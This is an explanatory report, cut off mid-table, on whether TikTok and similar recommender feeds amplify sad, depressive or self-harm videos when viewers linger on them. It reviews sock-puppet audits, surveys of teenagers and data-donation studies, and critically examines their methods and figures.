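# Recommender feeds and depressive or self-harm content

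## How does a video feed learn from what people watch?

A recommender system is software that ranks items, here short videos, by how a given user will probably respond to them. It produces a feed, a continuous stream of videos that the viewer swipes through. TikTok's For You page is the best-known example; YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels work similarly. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) examined 9.2 million video views donated by 347 TikTok users and found that only about 10% came from accounts the user already followed. For nearly all the rest, the system has to infer from behaviour what the user might watch.

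One concern is that someone who feels sad may linger on sad videos, and the system may treat this as interest and recommend more of them. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop, because recommendations affect what people watch, which then affects later recommendations. A feed that has narrowed to one theme is called a filter bubble or, more colloquially, a rabbit hole.

### From a large pool to the next video

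TikTok's introduction to its own recommendation system sets out five steps:

- **Selection.** The system retrieves a large number of videos that have passed moderation and are eligible for the For You feed.
- **Prediction.** Machine-learning models estimate how likely this viewer is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip each video, and to spend a certain time watching it.
- **Ranking.** The system combines the estimates into one score per video and sorts the pool by score.
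- **Similarity check.** It swaps out top-ranked videos that are too much alike, for instance because they use the same sound.
- **Rules.** Further rules apply at various points. One of them keeps videos by creators under 16 out of recommendations.

The predictions draw on the viewer's own record, on features of the video such as its hashtags and length, and on what other people did. If you and another user both engaged with the same two videos, the system may predict that you will respond to a third one from that user's history. If the people who lingered on one breakup video also lingered on another, that overlap can be enough to link the two without anyone labeling them "sad".

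TikTok does not publish the weights in its score. The nearest thing to a public formula comes from an internal document that leaked to the *New York Times* in 2021. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the simplified version:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The *Times* did not define the terms, but P seems to be a predicted probability, E an expected playing time, and V the value the company puts on each response. If so, a like with a 3% chance of happening adds little to the score unless V(like) is very large, whereas every video has some expected playing time. The formula is five years old and has probably changed.

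Meta describes a procedure much like TikTok's for posts from friends, pages and groups on Facebook. The system gathers the available posts, collects signals, makes predictions and computes a relevance score. One of its more than 100 prediction models estimates how long a person will watch a video. Meta also notes that likes are a strong signal for some people, but that time spent reading may be more useful for people who never like posts.

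### Why watching counts for more than liking

Users deliberately express preferences through explicit signals, such as likes, follows and pressing "not interested". The system also infers their interests from implicit signals, such as how long they watch and what they skip or replay.

Implicit signals such as watch time dominate mainly because there are so many of them. In *VK-LSVD*, Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026) released six months of anonymised records from the short-video service of VK, a large Russian social network. The records cover 40.77 billion views, each with a watch time, but users pressed "like" only about once in every 35 views and "dislike" about once in every 3,400. A system that relied only on these buttons would learn nothing about users' reactions to most of the videos they saw. TikTok users seem to like videos more often, but still only a small share of them. The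 people whom Zannettou and colleagues studied liked 6% of the videos they saw from accounts they did not follow, and this rose to 12% over 120 days.

Experiments support this, though less clearly. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts with scripted behaviour and record what the platform shows them. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier audits of this type and found that watching a video had the strongest effect on later recommendations, and that the effect grew when the account watched for longer or more than once. One of the earlier audits had found that following had the strongest effect. The difference may be partly an artefact, because account data the team later requested from TikTok suggested that the web version did not always register likes and follows.

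*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers about YouTube Shorts, treats likes, dislikes and shares as stronger indicators than watch time, which is noisy. A long watch can mean enjoyment or passivity, and a short one can mean dislike or quick satisfaction. The paper's model therefore separates how much a person watches, how actively they respond, and whether the response is favourable. In live tests, it raised a main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

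The third of those components is the most relevant to low mood. "Favourable" is judged from evidence such as likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys about the video. A lonely person who watches a video about loneliness to the end and likes it would presumably count as satisfied, regardless of how the video affected their mood.

### How the loop closes, and how fast it could run

The feed uses each response to make its next prediction. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, the company that developed TikTok, built to do this. The system logs what a user does, pairs the action with the information the model had when it made the recommendation, and trains on the pair straight away. Every few minutes, it sends updated values to the servers that rank items. Only part of the model needs updating that often, chiefly the strings of numbers that represent particular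 users and items. The engineers say they update it so quickly because a person's interests can change from one minute to the next. They name BytePlus Recommend, a service for other businesses, as the product that uses Monolith, so the paper is better evidence of what ByteDance could do in 2022 than of exactly what runs behind TikTok's For You page.

A toy example shows how such a loop can compound. It is an illustration and not any company's algorithm.

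Suppose that 5% of the videos in a feed are sad. The viewer watches each sad video for 20 seconds and every other video for 10. For the next round, the feed takes the odds of a sad video (the sad share divided by the share of everything else) and multiplies them by the ratio of watch times:

new odds = old odds × (20 ÷ 10)

The odds therefore double each round.

| Round | Odds, sad to other | Sad share of the feed |
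|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 : 95 | 5% |
| 1 | 10 : 95 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 20 : 95 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 40 : 95 | 29.6% |
| 4 | 80 : 95 | 45.7% |
| 5 | 160 : 95 | 62.7% |

In effect, the rule gives each theme the same share of the next round's videos as it had of the viewer's time in this round. In a first round of 100 videos, the five sad ones take up 100 of the 1,050 seconds watched, or 9.5%.

The viewer in this example keeps watching sad videos for 20 seconds and others for 10, without liking or searching for anything or developing a stronger taste for sadness. If the viewer watched sad videos for 11 seconds instead of 20, those videos would still pass half of the feed, but after 31 rounds instead of five. In both cases, their share approaches 100% if the process continues.

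### Why real feeds level off

In two studies, feeds showed more of a topic that an account engaged with, but kept showing other subjects too. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran accounts that liked and rewatched every gaming or food video they were shown and followed its creator. The topic's share of the feed began to rise after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Over runs of about a week, the topic made up between 52% and 67% of what the accounts saw. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used the mobile app and accounts that engaged less. These accounts searched for a topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and watched 25 of the results, then watched any on-topic video in full and skipped the rest. On-topic videos made up 38% to 44.5% of the next 200, compared with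 1.5% to 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything.

Some of the variety in a feed comes from exploration, which means showing people things they have given no sign of wanting in order to find out whether they do. TikTok (2023) says this is intentional and acknowledges that a system built for relevance risks making the feed increasingly uniform. Mosnar and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that only 30% to 50% of the videos in a TikTok feed reflect the user's own interests and interactions. Variety also has a commercial motive. According to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, the leaked document shows that engineers expected people to get bored and leave if they saw only one type of video, and proposed a daily limit on videos with the same tags. Safeguards also limit how closely the feed follows what a person watches, either by keeping certain videos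 out or by dispersion, which means spacing out videos on one theme.

It is not obvious how much exploration protects users. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) modelled a user whose interest in an item rises after each click and falls after each refusal. In the simulations, the feed narrowed fastest when the system always chose the items whose appeal reinforced itself most strongly. It narrowed slowest when the system recommended items at random, but this only delayed the narrowing. Some exploration could even speed it up by uncovering the items to which the user was most susceptible. In theory, a steadily growing pool of items could prevent the narrowing if the system also capped how often each item appeared. These results come from simulations of an assumed user, not measurements of people.

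The same paper uses "filter bubble" for the system's narrowing selection and "echo chamber" for a change in the user's own interest through repeated exposure. The toy feed contains only a filter bubble.

### Three kinds of content

"Sad videos" is a loose label. It covers at least the following:

- content that promotes suicide or self-harm, which breaks platform rules and which platforms undertake to remove
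- permitted content about sadness, loneliness or breakups, which may be harmless one video at a time but could do harm when repeated
- supportive content, such as accounts of recovery, coping strategies and encouragement to seek help

Platforms can also leave a video up without promoting it. TikTok makes some videos ineligible for the For You feed because it considers them unsuitable for a broad audience. Sad videos that the rules allow are mostly neither removed nor excluded from the feed. The similarity check might catch some of them, but the published examples are of videos with the same sound or the same creator, and two breakup videos may share neither.

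The boundaries also blur within single videos. The clearest evidence comes from Grant-Allen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok*. In June 2023 the team opened a new account, identified ten of the most-viewed hashtags related to self-harm and suicide, and collected the top English-language videos under each. Two coders independently analysed the resulting 188 videos and found five main themes:

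- emotional distress
- hope and recovery
- grief and remembrance
- social functions, such as dark humour, and also glamorisation
- shame and guilt

Many videos fitted more than one theme, and well-intentioned videos were not reliably harmless. Eight of the ten hashtags referred to awareness, prevention or recovery, yet some videos included details that safe-communication guidelines advise against even in a hopeful story. Tributes to well-known people who had died by suicide often aimed to challenge stereotypes, but earlier research links such memorials to a risk of imitation. In-jokes about self-harm gave people company and a sense of belonging, but may also have made the behaviour seem normal. Two of the 188 videos showed self-harm or suicidal behaviour, which TikTok's rules forbid. The rules permit recovery stories and prevention messages, and creators of banned material often evade them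 with misspellings and euphemisms.

The sample came from hashtag searches on an account in Toronto, so it shows what was on the platform but not how often a feed would have served it or how it affected viewers.

### Who is vulnerable, and three separate questions

Grant-Allen and colleagues single out young people as especially susceptible to social contagion, the spread of behaviour and feeling from one person to another. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) add people with depression, and suggest that repeated exposure to milder material may matter as well as exposure to extreme material. People who have harmed themselves before are also vulnerable. Anyone going through a bad few weeks is vulnerable in a looser sense, because a system that updates within minutes can treat a passing mood as a lasting preference.

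Public debate about people who watch sad videos tends to mix up separate questions. One is whether lingering on sad videos brings more of them, and how many more. Researchers can answer that with artificial accounts and donated watch histories, without knowing how any viewer feels. Another is whether the feed affects mood. A feed full of sad videos could make a person feel worse, or the person could have felt worse already and chosen sad videos because of it. Telling these apart takes experiments or studies that follow the same people over time.

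Someone might accept that feeds fill up with sad content and that the content does harm, but still doubt a particular fix. For example, a filter that removed every video mentioning self-harm would also remove the recovery stories that Grant-Allen and colleagues found under the same hashtags.

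## Do feeds fill with sad content when a test account lingers on it?

TikTok feeds do partly fill with sad content when a test account lingers on it. In the most informative test so far, about 45% of the videos shown to accounts that lingered on mental-health videos carried a mental-health label, compared with 16% to 20% for accounts that watched every video for the same few seconds. It is much less clear how many of those videos were harmful, and test accounts cannot show how often real people get such a feed.

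### The early tests

The *Wall Street Journal* ran the best-known early test in 2021. An automated account lingered on sad videos, and after about 36 minutes 93% of the videos it received were sad. That figure comes from one account, and later audits have recorded lower percentages.

For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up two TikTok accounts in each of four countries, all posing as 13-year-olds. In each country, one account was "standard" and the other had a username that mentioned losing weight, which the group treated as a sign of vulnerability. The "vulnerable" accounts received 12 times as many recommendations for self-harm and suicide videos as the standard ones. When it announced the report, the Center (2022) also gave a rate of one harmful video every 39 seconds.

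The Star's *TikTok boosts posts about eating disorders, suicide* (2022) reports that the researchers also pressed "like", so the test doesn't show the effect of lingering alone. I would also be wary of the researchers' explanation for the twelvefold gap, that TikTok detects vulnerability from the username. With four accounts in each group, a chance difference in the first few videos could grow as the feed responds to each like.

 

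Amnesty International's *Driven into Darkness* similarly concluded that TikTok's feed can easily draw children who show an interest in mental health into rabbit holes of depressive and self-harm videos, though it gave no comparable numbers. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025) found that the harmful posts TikTok recommended to the foundation's researchers had more than 226,000 likes on average, and that 9% had at least a million. A few very popular posts raise that average, but the videos were not obscure.

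### Thirty accounts in January 2026

Jamie and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, came closest to testing the effect of lingering alone. They opened 30 new TikTok accounts and ran them from 1 to 7 January 2026. None of the accounts liked a video or followed a creator, and they differed only in what they searched for on the first day and how long they watched.

Half the accounts began with searches that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely". The other half searched for help, for example with "depression help". Each account ran two searches and watched seven results from each. It then scrolled through 40 videos a day in the For You feed, following one of three scripts:

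- Engaged accounts watched mental-health videos for about 32 seconds and everything else for about 7.
- Avoidant accounts did the reverse.
- Passive accounts watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each video as about mental health or not, using a screenshot and any text it could extract. This typically took about five seconds, which is partly why no account could leave a video before about seven seconds.

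With five accounts for each combination of search and script, the team collected 8,727 videos. The shares below are averages over the week.

| Script | First-day search | Labelled mental health | Labelled potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
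| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The comparison between engaged and passive accounts is the most useful because their behaviour differed in only one way. Both watched each unrelated video for about seven seconds, but engaged accounts spent an extra 25 seconds on each mental-health video. The extra time more than doubled the share of such videos in their feeds.

The gap between the groups took a few days to develop fully. On the first day, just after the searches, roughly a third of the videos in every group were about mental health or similarly sensitive subjects. That share dropped sharply in the passive and avoidant feeds on the second day and then stayed low. In the engaged feeds, it rose for several days, then levelled off below half.

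That plateau is close to the one Kaplan and colleagues found for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The two teams used different scripts and labels, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the similarity gives no reason to think that TikTok promoted mental-health videos more than hobby videos, or that it suppressed them.

### Searching for help changed the mix

The wording of the first-day searches barely affected how much mental-health content the engaged accounts received, but it did affect what kind. Accounts that had searched for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones, and the opposite was true for accounts that had expressed distress.

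Accounts that searched for help were still shown harmful videos. Those that then watched mental-health videos at length had about twice the share of harmful videos in their feeds as those that avoided them (17.8% against 8.8%). Looking for help and then watching what TikTok offers is sensible, but the system seems to treat it much like any other interest.

The "potentially harmful" category includes videos about suicide and self-harm, but also misinformation, unfounded self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity" (relentless cheerfulness that dismisses real distress). Toxic positivity and self-diagnosis were the most common types, and suicide and self-harm videos were slightly less common. A figure of 27% harmful therefore does not mean that a quarter of the feed promoted self-harm.

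### How much the labels can bear

One person checked the model's labels on a random sample of 100 videos. The model had flagged every mental-health video in the sample, but only about 63% of the videos it flagged were about mental health, partly because the team had instructed it to include unclear cases.

These errors matter most in the feeds with the least mental-health content. The model flagged 25.2% of all the videos in the study. If 37% of those flags were wrong, it was flagging about 11% of unrelated videos by mistake. Suppose that it made this mistake equally often in every feed. The true share of mental-health videos would then be:

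- about 39% for engaged accounts, instead of 45%
- 6% to 10% for passive accounts, instead of 16% to 20%
- 0% to 2% for avoidant accounts, instead of 11% to 13%

This is a rough correction based on a small sample, and the model probably made more mistakes in feeds full of borderline videos. But it suggests that the main result holds, with lingering still making a large difference after the correction, and a larger one in relative terms.

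Jamie and colleagues' secondary claim, that a single search has a lasting effect on a feed, looks weaker. They base it on the fact that mental-health videos never quite disappeared from the avoidant and passive feeds. But all 30 accounts had made such a search, so there was no account without one for comparison. The remaining videos could be an effect of the search, the normal background level for a new account, or labelling errors.

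The "harmful" labels are even less reliable. Their F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found, was about 64.5%. One finding that depends on these labels is that at least 98.5% of daily sessions included a potentially harmful video. But a model that wrongly flagged one harmless video in ten would flag at least one video in about 98.5% of 40-video sessions, even if none of the videos were harmful.

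The paper also gives two inconsistent figures for the harmful share of videos in the engaged accounts, 22.5% overall and 42.4% excluding search results. Only 14 of the roughly 294 videos each account watched were search results, so excluding them could raise 22.5% to about 23.6% at most. It seems reasonable to trust the ordering of the groups but put little weight on the exact level of harm.

The authors reply that comparisons between the groups remain sound because labelling errors should affect all of them about equally. This argument is persuasive for the large gap between engaged and passive accounts.

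The seven-second minimum also makes the avoidant results weak evidence of how far a determined viewer could clear sad content from a feed. People who dislike a video can swipe after one second, but the avoidant accounts had to watch at least seven, which is most of a ten-second clip. TikTok may have treated that as mild interest.

### Does the system follow a mood or a topic?

Someone in a low mood might linger on a breakup song, a video about a dying pet and a stranger crying in a car, which share a mood but not a subject. An audit of mental-health videos cannot show whether a feed would detect that shared mood, because mental health is itself a topic with its own hashtags and creators.

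In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two on TikTok. They designed a system to learn by trial and error which actions steer a feed towards a chosen kind of content. Running it in full would have taken thousands of videos per test, so they used a simpler version. A program classified each video from its description and audio, liked it if it matched the target, and skipped it otherwise. It continued for at least 100 videos, until four of the last ten had matched, then skipped through 50 more. A control account scrolled past 200 videos without liking any.

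When the target was simply "sad", the feed ended up no sadder than the control. Targets with a subject worked better:

- An account that liked videos about pets received about three times as many of them as the control.
- An account that liked sad videos about cats received about 2.2 times as much sad content of all kinds.
- An account that liked sad videos about mental health received twice as many of them as the control after about 125 videos, and three times as many by the end.

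Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok personalises by topic more than by sentiment. That would make sense if its system learns mainly from which videos the same people watch, since cat lovers are easier to pick out as a group than people who like anything sad.

The evidence for this is weak. The team ran each test once, and the accounts liked videos instead of lingering on them. The category of negative videos also mixed sadness with anger, yelling and violence. An account that likes both angry rants and sad songs is not imitating a person in low mood, so although its likes didn't shift the feed, we can infer little about what such a person would see.

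### YouTube and the pull of the current video

Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, studied mood on a larger scale, though in YouTube's "Up Next" list and not in a short-video feed. They used 560 signed-in accounts, each of which started from one video and then made 100 choices, each from a list of 20 recommendations. An account with an assigned emotion always chose the video whose transcript scored highest for that emotion. The emotion closest to low mood was "grievance", which they measured by counting words linked to sadness and discontent.

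Two kinds of comparison account make the design stronger than most. Control accounts started from the same videos but chose at random, which shows roughly how sad the recommendations would have been without any preference. Other accounts chose videos whose transcripts were richest in the letter "h". YouTube mostly did not appear to reinforce that preference as strongly as sadness, and the method would have been suspect if it had.

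Accounts that kept choosing sad videos received sadder recommendations than the controls. The average sadness score was 163% higher when they started from fitness videos and 148% higher when they started from gaming videos. It was about 60% higher when they started from news or randomly selected videos, but those two differences were not statistically significant.

For each video that an account chose, the researchers also collected the recommendations that YouTube gives to someone who is not signed in. YouTube had no watch history for these, so it based them on the video itself and on what other viewers had done. The signed-out recommendations were roughly 7% to 10% sadder than the personalised ones in three of the four categories. The exception was news, where the personalised recommendations were about 12% sadder.

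So most of the extra sadness seems to have come from the sad video on the screen, not from a profile YouTube had built of a sad viewer. If anything, the watch history reduced it slightly. Habib and Nithyanand suggest that personalisation may also serve other goals, such as variety.

They also checked this by requesting recommendations for a fixed set of videos that the accounts had not chosen for their emotional content, so any difference from the controls had to come from watch history. Recommendations ranged from 5% less sad to 6% sadder than the controls', and none of the differences was significant. For news videos, recommendations were about 14% angrier than the controls'. The paper concludes that emotional reinforcement persists across contexts, but its figures do not support that for sadness.

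It is unclear how much of this applies to TikTok or YouTube Shorts, where viewers do not pick from a list and the system has little except past behaviour to go on. The test accounts also always chose the saddest of 20 options, which no person would do so consistently. Counting sad words cannot distinguish a hopeless video from a recovery story. The paper is also visibly a draft, with placeholders for some of the sample sizes.

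### The Looks Trap

The most recent large claim comes from the campaign group that published *Deadly by Design*, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm. Antipov (2026) reports in *Опасный ролик каждые 29 секунд. Комплексы 13-летних оказались отличным товаром*, an article on a Russian security-news site, that the group published *The Looks Trap* on 19 November 2026. Researchers opened six TikTok accounts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, posing as 13-year-old boys who were unhappy with their looks. The researchers were mainly interested in "looksmaxxing", an online movement about becoming as attractive as possible, which mixes ordinary grooming advice with dangerous practices.

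Across 6,781 recommended posts, the group reported that:

- one account received a post related to suicide or self-harm within five minutes
- five of the six accounts had received such posts by the end
- about one post in four broke TikTok's own rules by the second hour, in the researchers' judgement
- suicide and self-harm posts were 19 times as common in the second hour as in the first

The last figure is the most striking but also the hardest to interpret, because neither Antipov's article nor the Center for Countering Digital Harm's campaign page, *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, gives the counts behind it. It could reflect an increase from one post to 19 or from 20 to 380. If the accounts saw similar numbers of posts in each hour, about 0.6% of second-hour posts would have concerned suicide or self-harm in the first case and about 11% in the second.

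The accounts' behaviour also changed during the test. The campaign page says the nineteenfold rise came after researchers "simulated worsening body anxiety". By the second hour, the accounts were behaving differently and TikTok had been learning about them for longer. Without accounts that kept to the original behaviour, there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from each change.

Antipov also reports that rule-breaking posts appeared every 29 seconds on average, but this figure depends heavily on how fast the accounts scrolled. If one post in four broke the rules, the accounts spent only about seven seconds on each post. At 30 seconds per post, the same feed would have shown a rule-breaking post every two minutes. The share of posts that break the rules is therefore a better measure than the time between them. The same applies to the 2022 figure of "every 39 seconds".

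The finding still matters, because a platform that recommends any self-harm content to an account registered to a 13-year-old has a problem, whether the count was 19 or 380. But the test cannot be used to estimate how many boys see such posts. Even if the six accounts were a random sample of boys who behave this way, a result of five out of six would be compatible with a true rate from about 36% to more than 99%.

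TikTok disputed the conclusions. It said that deliberately interacting with particular categories of posts does not reflect how teenagers normally behave, and that the results cannot be generalized to all its under-age users. It also pointed to its parental controls and its removal of banned material.

### What a scripted viewer can show

An audit tests how a feed responds to a particular way of watching. The feed can respond that way even if few people watch like that, so TikTok's objection is right about prevalence but doesn't answer the main charge. Safeguards are meant to protect the people who do watch like that, dwelling on sad or self-critical videos while feeling low. TikTok has the records to show whether these viewers get a different feed from the test accounts.

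The scripts leave out a lot of what people do. A person who lingers on a sad video may laugh at the next one, get bored, message a friend or put the phone down. The engaged accounts in the UCLA study gave every mental-health video the same 32 seconds for a week. That consistency makes cause and effect easier to see, but it probably also gives the system a clearer signal than most people do. The 45% may therefore be closer to what an unusually persistent viewer would get than to what a typical sad viewer would.

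New accounts are also easier to steer, because a few sad videos make up most of the data the system has on them. Someone who has watched football and cooking videos for five years might see a smaller shift. Habib and Nithyanand describe a similar contrast in earlier research on political content on YouTube. Audits with blank accounts consistently found that recommendations narrowed or became more extreme, but the effect was limited when recruited people followed a fixed path on their own accounts. No audit described here tested sad videos on accounts that already had a long and varied history.

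Mosnar and colleagues found that changes to TikTok and its content forced them to adapt the methods of the audits they were repeating, and that findings often held only for a short time. The fall from 93% in 2021 to 45% in 2026 may reflect changes to TikTok's system, but the two tests also used different scripts, labels and lengths of time, so the drop can't be read as an improvement. A regulator that wanted to know whether feeds were getting safer would have to run the same script with the same labels every few months.

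The UCLA study shows that watch time alone, without any likes, can fill much of a TikTok feed with mental-health videos. It is still unclear whether a feed can also learn to favor sad videos across topics. The only direct test on TikTok found no such effect, and the YouTube study attributed most of the effect it found to the video being watched.

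## What do real users' feeds show?

Most teenagers who see self-harm content online say they were not looking for it, and they see it most often through a feed. In a large English survey, about a third had seen some in the previous month, usually once or twice. Smaller studies suggest that people with symptoms of depression or an eating disorder get different feeds from other people, but it is much harder to tell whether the feed or the symptoms came first. There is also less evidence than headlines suggest that mental-health videos are unusually hard to get rid of.

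### How many teenagers see self-harm content

The largest count comes from the 2025 OxWell Student Survey, which covers schools and colleges in England, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. Bear, Soneson and colleagues analysed answers from 28,797 students aged 11 to 18 in *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (July 2026). Of these students, 34.5% had come across self-harm content online in the past month. The figure was 24% for boys, 42% for girls and 63% for trans and gender-diverse students.

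The researchers asked the exposed students how they had come across the content. Students could choose more than one answer.

| Route | Share of exposed students |
|---|---|
| It appeared in a feed or as a suggestion | 66.2% |
| It was embedded in unrelated content | 23.5% |
| Other | 15.1% |
| Accident, such as a misleading link | 12.1% |
| Someone shared it with them | 8.1% |
| They searched for it | 7.5% |

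Nearly three-quarters (72.9%) had seen it only through routes they had not chosen. Of everyone who answered, 22.5% had seen self-harm content through a feed suggestion in the past month.

Mina Fazel, the study's senior author, says in the University of Oxford's *New study reveals a third of adolescents have seen self-harm content online* (2026) that exposure is "not a rare occurrence". That is true of seeing such content at all, but repeated exposure, which a feedback loop would produce, is less common. Of the exposed students, 18.5% had seen it "several times", or about 6% of everyone who answered.

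Students decided for themselves what counted as self-harm content, and the survey had no question about what kind they had seen. Some of what they saw was probably recovery stories or prevention messages, so the 34.5% is not a count of harmful videos.

"Not looking for it" also doesn't rule out that a student's own viewing led to the recommendation. Bear and colleagues suggest one possible route: a student who lingers on videos about body image or emotional distress might receive self-harm content without ever searching for it. Another student might see a similar video only because the system was trying something new, and both would give the same survey answer.

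The answers on frequency are consistent with a feedback loop but don't establish one. Among students with only unsought exposure, 59% had seen the content just once or twice, compared with 30% of those who had only searched for it. Searching may have led feeds to suggest more, or the students who search may simply search often. The question also asked whether students had "come across" such content, so some who had searched for it may have answered no.

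When asked about their motives in the same survey in 2023, around two-thirds of people who had looked for self-harm content gave potentially positive reasons, such as finding support or meeting people with similar experiences. Searching for this content therefore doesn't always mean that someone wants harmful material.

Surveys by the Molly Rose Foundation, a campaign group, give higher figures over a shorter period, but for a wider category of content. *Half of girls saw high risk suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder* covers 1,897 pupils aged 13 to 17 in 20 schools, and 49% of the girls reported seeing "high risk" content on one of those four subjects within a week. Pupils with low wellbeing were more likely to report it. In a repeat survey in April and May 2026, the share was still around half of girls and over a third of all teenagers (Molly Rose Foundation, *Teens exposure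 to harmful content*, 2026).

A TikTok spokesperson told The Independent that the first survey took "a simplistic view of a complex topic" and treated health and wellness content as inherently risky. This objection is partly reasonable for videos about depression, because a video that one teenager finds bleak may be how another first learns that other people feel the same way. The objection is weaker for content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which TikTok's rules forbid.

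### Do people with symptoms get different feeds?

In the Oxford data, students with more depressive symptoms were more likely to have seen self-harm content by every route. After adjusting for anxiety, loneliness, bullying and several other factors, the odds of having seen it only by unsought routes, rather than not at all, were 1.53 times as high for each standard deviation increase in depression score. For example, if 27% of students with average scores had seen it only by unsought routes and the rest had not seen it, the share among students one standard deviation higher would be about 36%. The association was stronger for students who had only searched for it, whose odds were 2.3 times as high.

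But these figures rely on memory. A student who feels low may be more likely to notice a self-harm video and to remember it a month later. Studying the feed itself avoids this problem.

Carole Leung and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas studied real users' feeds in *Neural emotional processing of personally recommended short-video content and depressive symptoms*, published in June 2026. According to epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026), a synopsis for doctors, they recruited 60 psychology undergraduates, mostly women, with an average age of 20. Each participant watched one set of short videos from their own TikTok or Instagram account and another from new accounts with no viewing history, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

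The team also sorted the recommended videos by subject. Roughly 20% were about friendships and romantic partners, the most common subject, and the team rated each of these as positive, neutral or negative. Participants with more depressive symptoms saw fewer positive relationship videos and more neutral and negative ones. The link remained after accounting for sex and total screen time, so it does not simply reflect depressed students spending longer on their phones.

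The result is useful because it concerns ordinary videos, which didn't have to mention depression or self-harm. Most would presumably pass any moderation rule. For example, two students could each spend an hour on TikTok, one watching happy couples and the other watching people describe being left by a partner.

The brain measure is harder to interpret. Frontal alpha asymmetry is the difference in alpha waves between the left and right sides of the front of the brain. Alpha waves are a slow rhythm that weakens as a region becomes more active. Researchers usually read relatively greater activity on the right as a sign of negative emotion and withdrawal. Participants with more symptoms showed that pattern while watching their own feeds, but not the videos from new accounts. However, researchers still debate how reliable the measure is and how specific it is to any clinical condition, according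 to *Group-specific associations among sleep quality, depressive symptoms, and frontal alpha asymmetry*, a study of college students.

The study also does not show that personalised feeds made people feel worse. On average, brain responses to the two sets of videos did not differ, and participants said they liked their own recommendations more. The association with symptoms appeared for only one set, but with 60 people that could easily happen even if the true associations were similar. The study was a pilot, and the team is now collecting data from 13- to 16-year-olds.

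*A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* describes an earlier study, from 2021, that scanned the brains of 30 TikTok users as they watched the same two kinds of video. The users' own recommendations produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, a set of regions associated with thinking about oneself. This suggests that people process a personalised feed differently, but not that the feed is sadder.

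### Eating disorders as a parallel

The closest well-measured parallel comes from research on eating disorders. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) summarises a data-donation study led by Griffiths, in which users gave researchers their TikTok records. The study covered more than a million videos and compared people with eating disorders to healthy controls.

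TikTok showed the people with eating disorders more videos about appearance, dieting and exercise than it showed the controls, and more "toxic" videos that promote eating disorders. The difference did not depend on which videos they had liked. They were only slightly more likely than the controls to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to be shown them.

Griffiths and colleagues think this suggests a feedback loop driven by passive signals such as watch time, which fits the UCLA results. But people like very few of the videos they see, so someone could search for dieting videos or watch them repeatedly and still like almost none of them. The gap between exposure and likes therefore doesn't show that TikTok pushed the videos on people who had no interest in them.

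The two groups spent a statistically indistinguishable amount of time on TikTok, but people with eating disorders found it much harder to stop. They also reported comparing their appearance with what they saw on TikTok more often, by 0.86 standard deviations, which is a large difference. As in Leung's study, measuring only screen time would not have revealed these differences.

The same mechanism could apply to low mood, since a system that responds to watch time does so whatever the viewer's reason for watching. But dieting and fitness are distinct topics, and Le and colleagues' small experiment suggested that TikTok responds more readily to topics than to moods. I therefore expect the eating-disorder results to apply best to people who watch recognisable mental-health content, and less well to someone who lingers on sad songs one day and sad films the next.

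### Are mental-health videos harder to get rid of?

The most widely quoted evidence comes from a December 2025 *Washington Post* analysis, also available as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?*. Nearly 900 TikTok users in the United States sent the *Post* their watch histories. The *Post* downloaded the 14.8 million videos in those histories and sorted them by topic using keywords in the transcripts and on-screen text.

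The *Post* found that it took an average of 2.2 skips to undo the effect of watching one full mental-health video, compared with 1.3 for videos about cats or politics. It concluded that mental-health content is "stickier" than many other topics, meaning that watching it brings more of the same and that it is harder to remove from the feed afterwards.

For each mental-health video, the *Post* counted how many of the previous 50 videos and how many of the next 50 were about mental health. It then averaged the change separately for videos that people watched at least 90% of and for videos they skipped. The *Post* didn't explain in its published note how it converted these averages into a number of skips, but the obvious way is to divide the average rise after a watch by the average fall after a skip.

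If so, there is a problem. Suppose TikTok shows someone four mental-health videos in a stretch of 50, and would have shown the same four whatever the person did. The person watches the first, gets bored and skips the other three.

| Video | Response | Others before it | Others after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Watched | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Second | Skipped | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Third | Skipped | 2 | 1 | −1 |
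| Fourth | Skipped | 3 | 0 | −3 |

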